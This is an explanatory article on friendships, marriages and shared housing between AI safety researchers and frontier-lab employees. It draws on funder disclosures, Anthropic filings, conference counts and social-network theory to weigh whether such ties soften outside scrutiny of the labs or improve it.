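# Social ties between the AI safety community and frontier lab employees

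## The two groups and how they came to overlap

Many people who study, fund, test or criticise frontier labs from outside have friends, housemates or spouses who work inside them. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Most of the outsiders belong to the AI safety community, which consists of the researchers, funders, evaluators, advocates and writers who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

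Social ties to lab employees might make a safety researcher's work worse or better. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the labs that tests their models and investigates their incidents. In 2026 it found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because AI itself was helping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Suppose the researcher writing the next such report shares a house with an Anthropic engineer and went to university with two others. She might go easy on the company without noticing. She might judge its models as strictly as ever but find it awkward to raise some subjects, such as its leaders' motives. Or she might do better work than a stranger would, because she has learnt over dinner which of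 the company's tests to ask about.

This researcher is invented, but her position is common. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* claims that one would struggle to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, coworkers or lovers "working in their office or in a frontier lab". The "or" weakens the claim, since a friend in the same office isn't a tie to a lab. The claim is also a reporter's impression, not a count. Transformer is an AI news site whose main funder also funds much of the field it describes.

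### Rationalists, effective altruists and lab staff

Many of the people came from two social movements. One is the rationalist community, which grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong, where members try to reason explicitly from evidence and probabilities. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. According to Transformer, many prominent safety researchers credit his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. Many of them publish first on LessWrong. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, California, as the community's conference centre and clubhouse.

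Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to try to work out where a donation or a career will help others most. An AFP explainer in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard traces the movement's roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not reduce the duty to save a life. EA's main causes are global poverty, factory farming and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. Many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that equating the movement with AI safety would be false and that global health has received much more money for years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

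Observers disagree about how far effective altruism (EA) and rationalism coincide. AFP's explainer describes heavy overlap in membership and ideas. Noahpinion's *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture*, by a blogger who has spent much of the past 25 years around the city's tech workers, treats EA as a largely separate movement that appeals to some rationalists and took up AI safety after the basic ideas were in place. They differ mostly about intellectual ancestry. Both accept that the social circles overlap, which is what matters for a question about friendship.

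Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many adherents of these movements took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, drawn above all by safety work. A safety researcher employed by a lab therefore belongs to both groups, which are distinguished by employment. Outside scrutiny of a lab means scrutiny by people it does not employ, whatever else they have in common with its staff.

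Members of the two groups often have a lot in common. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which the average age was 32.4, 68.8% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily, and it makes the influence of those ties harder to judge. Two people of the same age, schooling and politics who worry about the same catastrophe may agree about Anthropic because they are friends, or they may just as easily have become friends because they already agreed about such things.

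### A small field with few employers

The two groups overlapped before the labs were commercially successful. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and academics have dismissed its concerns for most of the time since. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that they saw people worried about extinction as "very fringe". A few established scholars took an interest, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who set up a centre at Berkeley in 2016. Otherwise, someone who wanted to work on the problem in the 2010s could join DeepMind or one of a few nonprofits, or find a donor. Federal agencies had little interest in the subject, and the donors who were interested were very often effective altruists.

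Meanwhile, that movement had been gaining money and followers. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how effective charities are. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Some in the movement then adopted longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and gave AI higher priority. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, became the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky once roomed with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and later married Amodei's sister Daniela.

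Elon Musk, who wanted to guard against the threat he believed AI posed, founded OpenAI with others in 2015. Two years later, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave it $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The safety community thus had a stake in OpenAI's success before it had much reason to criticise the company.

In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. Many of them had held senior posts at OpenAI, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played a part.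 Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many came from EA. Accounts of the Amodeis' own ties to EA differ. Scribner notes that neither has identified as an effective altruist, while Khaleej Times describes Dario as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it.

People also moved between the labs and the nonprofits, in both directions. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit METR grew out of. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Commercial pressure drove some of these moves. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish from around 2022, and that researchers who wanted fewer constraints often chose nonprofits. Joe Carlsmith went the other way, leaving the funder Open Philanthropy after nearly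 seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), which he showed to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. People who change employers usually keep their old friends, so moves like these create social ties even when no one intends them to.

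Geography also helped the two groups overlap. Berkeley and San Francisco are 13 miles apart, London is the field's other centre, and in EA and rationalist circles researchers sometimes live with and date only one another. These friendships then influence hiring. Choosing people you know is a sensible way to save time, but it keeps the circle small. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer it was much easier to take on somebody he already knew than "a random person from the internet".

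People in these overlapping groups still disagree. In autumn 2026 a community organiser, Dony Christie, held a picnic about AI risk in a San Francisco park that he chose because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a couple of dozen guests from startups, large technology firms, research nonprofits and activist groups. One guest, who had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month and wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development, told a researcher from a software company that he strongly disagreed with her view that safety was an engineering problem.

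### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's early staff came largely from one community, but the company has grown more than fivefold since 2024. Its registration statement, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, put the workforce at roughly 940 when that year ended and at 5,300 on 30 September 2026. At least four in five employees must therefore have joined after 2024, so what was true of the founding staff may not be true of the whole company. Ties to the safety community are probably most common among the longest-serving employees. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of that day. According to Nolan, it had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. By then some prominent safety figures had openly broken with the company.

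EA became a target in Washington. After several AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that EA-linked organisations formed part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies went on to cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". These attacks give people a reason to deny an EA affiliation and their opponents a reason to allege one, so neither a denial nor an accusation is worth much without a record of who knows, lives with or works alongside whom.

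### Softening, acceptability and information

Three claims about the effects of these ties are easy to confuse. The most familiar is softening, in which a tie makes criticism milder, later or private, or prevents it. This causal link is hard to show, because an evaluator who writes kindly about a lab where she has friends may have found that the lab did well. Showing it requires comparing her writing with that of people who saw the same evidence but had no tie, or with her own writing about a lab where she knows nobody.

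Acceptability concerns which criticisms people feel able to make. A community might welcome harsh technical criticism of a model but still consider it rude to ask whether a well-liked member should be working on that model. If so, its criticism could stay harsh on average while entire subjects went undiscussed. This could also affect people with no friends at any lab, since they write for the same forums and learn the same norms.

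Access to information is an argument for these ties. Outsiders have few formal ways to learn what goes on inside a lab. Only the developers can examine the most advanced models directly, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Outsiders may therefore have no other source than a friend who works there. Transformer says close connections make possible the collaboration and information-sharing the field needs, but also create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest, because they could bias a person's judgement whether or not they do.

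All three claims can hold for a single friendship. An engineer who tells his housemate that the company rushed a safety test gives her information that no stranger would learn, and also a strong reason not to publish it.

### What usually comes with a tie

A social tie means friendship, kinship, marriage or partnership, shared housing, or shared membership of a community. Institutions often have rules only for financial and employment ties, which are separate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the general power to elect a majority of the company's directors. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Trust as an independent group of "financially disinterested" trustees. A trustee could meet that description and still have close friends on Anthropic's staff.

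Personal and professional reasons for joining a lab tend to come together. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, written from memory four years later, Vendrov (2026) describes how the company recruited him in late 2022. His other offer was a two-month contract at OpenAI, where he would have worked with a friend. An Anthropic co-founder won him over with a long, enjoyable talk about how to make AI go well, and a recruiter asked whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. Friendship, career, conviction and money all bore on his decision.

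The sums are large enough to outweigh most other influences. Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise prices on 30 June 2026, by the company's own estimate of its share value. Someone married to an early employee has a social tie to the company and, quite possibly, a fortune that depends on its reputation. Grants have a less direct influence. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into its AI programme since January 2024, and a researcher who lives on such money may take care not to annoy people the funder admires. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, pointed to the "sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers" to explain why so many people had taken up mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to understand a model's internal workings). His charge is about patronage, and it could be true even if the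 people involved had no social ties.

Model access and career prospects can produce the same caution. An evaluator needs a lab's permission to test an unreleased model, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. A doctoral student in computer science earns roughly a fifth of what the median technical employee at OpenAI earns, and may hope to apply there.

Critics of the community seldom separate these things. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a partisan investigation in a conservative student paper, links advocacy groups to EA through past jobs, political donations, grants, forum accounts and "close, personal relationships", as if each were evidence of the same thing. A forum account shows very little about whom a person would hesitate to offend. To attribute someone's mild judgement of a lab to friendship, one would want to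 compare a critic who has friends there but no equity, grant, access or job at stake with one who has those stakes but no friends there. Marriage and shared membership of LessWrong are both social ties, but a marriage would probably affect someone's judgement more.

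## Which ties are on record, and how many there are

AI safety researchers are neither required nor expected to disclose who they live with. Social ties have become public mostly because an organisation disclosed them or a journalist investigated. The public record is therefore small and over-represents organisations that publish a lot about themselves.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed ties to OpenAI staff under the heading "Relationship disclosures" when it published its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

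With the grant, Open Philanthropy promised $10 million a year for three years and gained a part in running OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board of directors, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work, and he planned to visit the office about once a week. At the time, he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

Open Philanthropy said openly that it cared more about this partnership than about what the money would pay for. It hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and to learn more about AI research by getting to know the researchers. Both organisations were in San Francisco and some of their staff already had "informal relationships", which Open Philanthropy expected to help them communicate productively. It also thought it could introduce OpenAI to people worried about AI risk, such as those at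 the Future of Humanity Institute, which it funded too. It did not discuss whether the existing relationships might make it harder to judge OpenAI.

These ties could have influenced Open Philanthropy's choice of organisation. It wanted to get close to one that was openly working towards transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of its technical advisers worked at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether it had relied on those two. Even if it had, many people following the field in 2017 would have named the same two organisations, and OpenAI did become as important as Open Philanthropy thought it might. It was much harder to judge whether a partnership would make OpenAI any safer, so a housemate's good opinion could have counted for more in that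 judgement.

Open Philanthropy also called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us". It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but by 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements. Karnofsky and his housemates may have persuaded each other, or OpenAI may have changed its position. Open Philanthropy cited newer OpenAI publications that suggested OpenAI had changed. OpenAI staff reviewed the explanation before it was published, so it is unlikely to reveal any private doubts.

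### Karnofsky's later roles

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, who previously worked at OpenAI. He has disclosed that he has a financial interest in both companies through her. He later gave up his authority over grants and began working on AI risk as an analyst. One reason he gave was that, given his marriage, Open Philanthropy would benefit if people were clearer about his role in its funding decisions.

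One reader thought this might make matters worse, since Karnofsky would now be trying to influence national policy, and asked whether he would do anything about the shares. Karnofsky replied that selling them was his wife's decision, and that they carried voting rights that mattered to how Anthropic was run. He also said that selling would hardly reduce the conflict, because he would still be married to the company's president. This last point is a good one, since even if a wife sold every share, her husband would still not want to see her company fail or hear people call it reckless.

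He added that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that what he argued for would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. He did not expect everyone to find this reassuring. The shares have since become far more valuable, and each co-founder was worth about $20 billion when the company went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026).

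Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. He led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company will manage the risks of its models, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Since he no longer judges the company from outside, his marriage no longer gives an outside observer a conflict of interest. But his move may have created several other conflicts, because anyone who worked under him at the funder and still makes grants there may now have a friend at Anthropic.

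The new policy recommends that AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky raised a problem with this on LessWrong, writing that many employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit could depend on donations from Anthropic shareholders without owning any shares itself.

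His remark is also evidence of how common these ties are. He knows both groups well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since the ties are awkward for his own policy. But he wrote only "a lot of our employees", which could mean 50 people or 500.

### Paul Christiano and Anthropic's trustees

After working at OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In 2023 he became one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a share in overseeing the company. Six years earlier he had been living in the same house as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. Christiano's wife, Ajeya Cotra, led AI funding at Open Philanthropy, which funds safety research outside the labs.

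When Transformer wrote about the field's insularity, shortly after Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, Christiano was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Transformer described his wife as a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Neither job was at a lab. Christiano's known ties to lab staff came from his years at OpenAI and from the house, and friendships that old may have lapsed or deepened without outsiders knowing.

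In 2023 critics noticed that all five founding trustees had some link to Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny had started an organisation with more than $40 million from Open Philanthropy. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that Open Philanthropy had given over $100 million in seven years. Neil "Buddy" Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew. Zachary Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years, more than half of them as chief of staff.

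Apart from Christiano's, these ties come from funding or employment, and they are to a funder rather than to Anthropic. They make friendships with Anthropic's founders more likely, because the funder's former head was married to one of them. But a grant to a health charity is weak evidence that its director would hesitate to overrule Dario Amodei. The critics had good evidence that Anthropic recruited its trustees from a narrow circle, but much less evidence about who in that circle was close to whom.

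The trust's membership now extends partly beyond the AI safety community. Shah chairs it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), but Anthropic has also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust still looked like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body. Trustees from other fields are less likely to have old friends on Anthropic's staff, but they may also be worse at noticing when staff give them an incomplete answer about a model.

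The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public, calls the trustees financially disinterested, but that description does not extend to the directors they choose. One of those directors, Vas Narasimhan, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined the board in April 2026 and is one of the two members of its safety and risk committee. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* found, in the prospectus's section on dealings with insiders, that a company wholly owned by Narasimhan and his wife had bought Anthropic preferred shares for $9,999,614.

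His wife is mentioned only because she part-owns the company that bought the shares. Sections of this kind record transactions between a company and its insiders or their families. A director who had been the chief executive's closest friend since school but had never done business with the company would have nothing to report there.

Family ties among Anthropic's own leaders are easier to see. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, so the chief executive's sister helps choose candidates for the board that supervises him. Investors can read about this arrangement in a public filing and allow for it, which they can't do for a friendship between an evaluator and an engineer.

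The best public evidence of evaluators' social ties is their career history. Some METR staff once worked at frontier labs, and Transformer found that METR had also hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors) and 80,000 Hours (an EA careers organisation). Former colleagues often become friends, but a list of past employers can't show which of them did.

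The record has little about OpenAI after 2017 and less about Google DeepMind, but that doesn't mean their staff have fewer friends among outside researchers. Open Philanthropy chose to publish who lived in Karnofsky's house, and relying only on such disclosures would make the most open organisations look the most compromised.

### Shared houses, offices and conferences

Most ties will never appear in a disclosure because the people involved don't hold positions that require one. The places where the two groups spend time together are better documented. Group houses, which several unrelated adults share, are among the most intimate of these places. The best-known example is the house in the OpenAI disclosure. Housemates hear about each other's bad days at work, so living together is a stronger tie than using the same forum.

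Shared offices bring together far more people. In August 2021 Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley for people working on catastrophic risks and on rationalist and EA projects. It decided to close the office in early 2023, after its leaders came to doubt that supporting this community was doing good. Lightcone counted the different keycard holders who came in each week of 2022, except the first three weeks. This count missed guests, and Lightcone thought true attendance was 30% to 50% higher.

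Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office over its lifetime. This included 200 to 300 people missing from the keycard data because they came as guests, for parties or in weeks that the count left out. That implies the data covered about 300 people. Lightcone spent around $35,000 a month on food and drink at the office, which gave members a reason to stay and eat together.

This is unusually solid evidence that hundreds of people had the chance to get to know one another, but much weaker evidence about ties to labs. Three hundred people make almost 45,000 possible pairs, and a door log can't show which pairs became friends. The published count also doesn't separate lab employees from everyone else, so a breakdown by employer would have been more useful here than the total.

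One visitor worked at the office for a summer while training with MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. This person estimated that being able to talk to so many alignment researchers had more than tripled their own speed of learning. That is a single self-report by someone who was sorry to see the office go, but it explains why the field keeps building such places. Constellation, another shared office in Berkeley, also houses people from different safety organisations. Lightcone moved on to Lighthaven, its conference venue, which hosts events for changing audiences instead of a fixed set of members. Lighthaven's visitors may meet more people than the office's members did, but they are less likely to see the same ones every day.

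### What the counts can show

The most direct comparison between labs comes from conference registrations. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined.

The 30 people were a very small share of Anthropic's staff at the time, between 0.6% and 3.2% going by its headcounts at the end of 2024 and in September 2026. Three of them were recruiters, who presumably went to hire. The contrast with the other four labs is harder to discount. Together they almost certainly employed more people than Anthropic, so the gap per employee was probably even wider. Location might partly explain Google DeepMind's absence, because many of its researchers are in London, but OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

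Conference registrations are still an indirect measure of friendship. They miss an engineer who is married to an evaluator but never registers, and they include a new recruit who registers but knows nobody. So the figures are good evidence that Anthropic's staff are more involved in effective altruism than staff at other labs, but poor evidence of how many have friends who study the company. The Giving What We Can pledge has the same problem, since people can sign it without ever meeting. Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and Anthropic's Amanda Askell have all signed it. Transformer thinks that "dozens, if not hundreds" of their colleagues almost certainly have too, but that is a guess with a very wide range.

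In an online discussion among members of the community, one participant gave a much bolder estimate, claiming that about 55% of the safety people in effective altruism, weighted by talent, worked at Anthropic. This participant had built spreadsheets over several years and tried the number out on others, and said that listing organisations with full-time safety staff gave an even higher share, though probably because of overcounting. Another participant doubted the claim, especially if it was meant to include non-technical people. Weighting by talent also makes the total depend on the estimator's opinion of each person. The figure is better evidence of a well-connected insider's impression than of the actual share.

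Ties to labs would be very common even if the share of the field working at frontier labs were much lower than 55%. Suppose a safety researcher has ten close friends in the field, drawn at random. If one in five people in the field worked at a frontier lab, the chance that none of her friends did would be about 11% (0.8^10). The chance would be about 35% if one in ten did, and about one in 3,000 if 55% did. This lends some support to Transformer's impression that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without friends at labs.

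The ties are probably spread less evenly than the calculation implies. People make friends at work and in their own city, so some outside researchers must have many friends at labs while others, particularly those far from California and London, have none. An average of two friends each could mean that everybody has two, or that a fifth of people have ten and the rest have none. In the second case, it would be easy to find an evaluator with no ties to the lab.

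None of these counts comes from asking outside researchers how many people they are close to at each lab. A survey of a representative sample would be awkward but possible. Its designers would first have to decide who belongs to the field, which members of the community already dispute. For example, some would include everyone who has received a small grant with "AI safety" in the description, and some would leave out Anthropic staff who build models and have little contact with safety research. The survey would also need to distinguish partners and housemates from friends and acquaintances. It would need separate answers for each lab, because a researcher with four friends at Anthropic and none at OpenAI could have a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic but not OpenAI. People with the most delicate ties would probably be the least willing to answer, so the counts would tend to be too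 low.

Other, less intrusive data could narrow the uncertainty. Placement figures from a training programme such as MATS would show how many people from each cohort now work at labs and how many work elsewhere. Co-authorship records would show which outsiders collaborate closely with lab staff. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who complain that papers about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in one tight-knit community. Co-authorship data could test that claim, but co-authors aren't always friends, and spouses seldom appear as co-authors.

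### Why a growing lab can have more ties to outsiders

Anthropic's growth might be expected to weaken its links with the safety community. An invented example shows why this need not follow.

A hypothetical lab has 200 employees, 100 of whom came from the safety community. Another 400 members of the community work elsewhere, and each of the 100 employees has three close friends among them. Five years later the lab has 5,000 employees, 500 of whom came from the community, and 800 community members are outside the lab. Each of the 500 has three close friends among the 800. For simplicity, the other 4,500 employees have none.

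| Invented lab | At the start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 5,000 |
| Employees from the safety community | 100 | 500 |
| Their share of the staff | 50% | 10% |
| Community members outside the lab | 400 | 800 |
| Close friendships between the lab and these outsiders | 300 | 1,500 |
| Friends at the lab for the average outsider | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| Outside friends for the average employee | 1.5 | 0.3 |

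The community's share of the lab's staff has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but the average outsider has more than twice as many friends there. An employee could correctly say that the lab has become an ordinary company where few people know any safety researchers, even though an outside evaluator has never known so many people there. If friendship softens criticism, the effect depends on how many friends the evaluator has at the lab, not on the community's share of the staff. Her access to information depends on both, because she has more people to ask but is less likely to know anyone in the room when the lab's leaders discuss a particular decision.

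The example assumes that each recruit from the community has as many outside friends as the early ones did. Whether that is realistic depends on whom the lab hires. When a safety researcher joins a lab, her friendships with outsiders become ties between the lab and the outside, even though she has made no new friends. Her friendships with people already at the lab stop counting as such ties. If she has four close friends outside and two inside, the number of ties rises by two, and if those numbers are reversed, it falls by two. Hiring therefore adds ties as long as most of the typical recruit's friends in the field work outside the lab.

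Past that point the total falls, but the average outsider has more friends at the lab, so a detached evaluator is no easier to find. Suppose a field has 100 people with six close friends each, chosen at random from the field. When 55 of them work at the lab, there are about 150 friendships between the lab and the people outside it, or 3.3 for each of the 45 outsiders. When 80 work there, there are about 96, or nearly five for each of the 20 outsiders.

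## How a personal tie could distort scrutiny or improve it

An evaluator with a friend at a lab can learn things the lab hasn't published, but the friendship can also make her reluctant to publish them. Sociologists and economists developed theories of both effects long before frontier labs existed, mainly by studying job-seekers, clothing firms and company boards. Those theories give reasons to expect some ties to help scrutiny and others to harm it, but they can't establish how AI safety researchers behave.

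### Which friends bring news

*The Strength of Weak Ties*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1973), defined the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. He argued that the stronger the tie between two people, the more their circles of friends overlap. If Anna is close to both Ben and Cara, she spends a lot of time with each, so they will probably meet. People also tend to resemble their close friends, so Ben and Cara probably have something in common. If they disliked each other, Anna's loyalty to both would strain all three of them.

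Granovetter exaggerated slightly by assuming that two people with a close friend in common always know each other. He called a tie a bridge if it is the only path between two people in a network. If Anna is close friends with both Ben and Cara, her friendship with Ben can't be a bridge, because news can also get from her to Ben through Cara. So every bridge is a weak tie, except in odd cases where neither friend is close to anybody else. Granovetter (1983) later wrote that an acquaintance connects a group of close friends to another group they would otherwise never hear from.

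At a Michigan junior high school, 851 pupils each ranked their eight best friends. Rapoport and Horvath started from small random groups of pupils and followed their first and second choices, then the first and second choices of the pupils they had reached, until no new names came up. This reached the fewest pupils, while following seventh and eighth choices reached the most. A story that only best friends pass on therefore tends to stay within the same circle. An evaluator who hears it from three housemates may think she has three sources when all of them heard it from one engineer.

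Granovetter's data came from professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Among 54 who had found the job through a contact, 16.7% saw that contact at least twice a week at the time, 55.6% less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. According to a footnote in the paper, a colleague, Donald Light, objected that most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so most tips would come from acquaintances even if each close friend were a better source. If a typical job-changer saw 10 people twice a week and knew 190 others, then on Granovetter's figures each of the 10 would have been nearly four times as likely to supply the tip as each of the 190. Granovetter thought the objection inconclusive because nobody had good data on how many acquaintances people had. His study suggests that an evaluator should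 value having many acquaintances at a lab, but it gives her no reason to prefer one acquaintance to one close friend.

His theory implies that a friendship between a lab employee and an outside safety researcher is a poor source of new information if both belong to the same close circle. A Berkeley researcher who lives with someone on Anthropic's alignment team probably hears much the same things from her other friends. An acquaintance on the company's sales or security staff who is outside the rationalist social scene might know things that nobody in her circle has heard.

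Passing on a job tip carries little risk, but an engineer who reveals that his company rushed a safety test is risking his career, so he is much more likely to tell someone he trusts. The ideal source of confidential news would be a close friend who moves in different circles. Granovetter expected this combination to be rare, but it may be less rare among people who have just changed employers. He noted that someone who changes jobs links the old network to the new one. A researcher whose close friend leaves a nonprofit for a part of a lab the researcher doesn't know may therefore, for a while, have both trust and new information.

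Granovetter also suggested that people's trust in a leader depends heavily on whether they know someone who can vouch for him, and that leaders have little reason to be responsive to people with no direct or indirect connection to them. An outsider with friends at a lab may therefore get an answer from its chief executive where a stranger would not. She may also trust him more than his record warrants, because people she likes have told her that he means well.

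### Why a manager might tell a friendly monitor more

Trust also matters for a reason that economists have studied in company boards. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises a chief executive and monitors him. The chief executive knows things about the company that the directors don't, and has to decide whether to tell them. If he does, they can give him better advice, but they can also monitor him more closely and might stop him doing something he wants to do that would be bad for the shareholders.

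A chief executive has more reason to withhold information from an independent board, because it is a tougher monitor. Shareholders who insist on independence may end up with directors who are willing to challenge the chief executive but don't know enough to do it. Adams and Ferreira concluded that a board friendly to management can be best for shareholders.

As an invented example, suppose well-informed advice gains the chief executive 3 points and being overruled loses him 10. Directors overrule him 10% of the time if they have only public information, and more often if they know what he knows. How much more often depends on how independent they are. He gains by telling them what he knows if this raises their chance of overruling him by less than 30 percentage points, because 30% of 10 is 3.

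| Invented board | Chance of overruling him if informed | Expected cost to him of informing it | Does he inform it? | Chance that it overrules him in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very friendly | 15% | 0.5 | Yes | 15% |
| Fairly friendly | 35% | 2.5 | Yes | 35% |
| Independent | 60% | 5 | No | 10% |

The independent board interferes least, because it never learns what it would need to know to interfere. The very friendly board hears everything but does little about it. If the directors overrule the CEO only when he deserves it, shareholders want the toughest board that he will still talk to. In this example, that board would overrule him just under 40% of the time.

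Several of the assumptions fit a lab and a third-party evaluator such as METR quite well. The lab controls access to its unreleased models and internal documents. Its leaders have something to gain from openness because the evaluator's tests can reveal faults. Because the field is small, they also have a good idea of how tough each evaluator is before they decide what to share.

The assumptions fit journalists and campaigners much less well. A lab doesn't usually want advice from a reporter. It may still talk to a friendly one, but in return it hopes for sympathetic coverage, which doesn't benefit the public.

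Unlike outside critics, directors can also vote on what they learn in confidence without telling anyone else. An outsider who has promised secrecy may be unable to warn anybody. Her private knowledge could still make her overall verdict more accurate, and she could refuse to endorse the lab without giving her reasons. But if she can't publish either the facts or a verdict, the lab's trust in her does little to help anyone else.

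The model also has a single insider, whom the board monitors. Labs have thousands of employees, and some want more monitoring than their leaders do. An engineer who thinks his managers are behaving badly has a reason to tell the toughest critic he can find, since a gentle one might keep it quiet. For leaks of this kind, independent critics could learn more than friendly ones, the reverse of the model's prediction. Adams and Ferreira's argument is therefore a better guide to what a lab's leaders will share with an evaluator than to what unhappy staff will tell an outsider.

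Shareholders can choose how friendly a board to appoint, but nobody chose how many evaluators would live with Anthropic employees, so if evaluators as a group are about as friendly as they should be, that is luck. There may also be ways to get the information without relying on friendly evaluators. Adams and Ferreira compared companies that have one board with companies that have two, where different people can do the advising and the monitoring. A lab could similarly confide in sympathetic outside advisers while strangers evaluated its models, as long as the advisers kept its confidences. And if a law or contract required the lab to hand over particular documents, an evaluator would not need to be friendly to get them.

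### Groups in which everyone knows everyone

The shape of the group around two connected people matters too. Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, argued that relationships are useful because they create obligations and expectations, carry information and support social norms. He argued that closure, meaning that the people in a network know one another, helps with obligations and norms. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, a closed group can enforce obligations in a way that scattered individuals can't.

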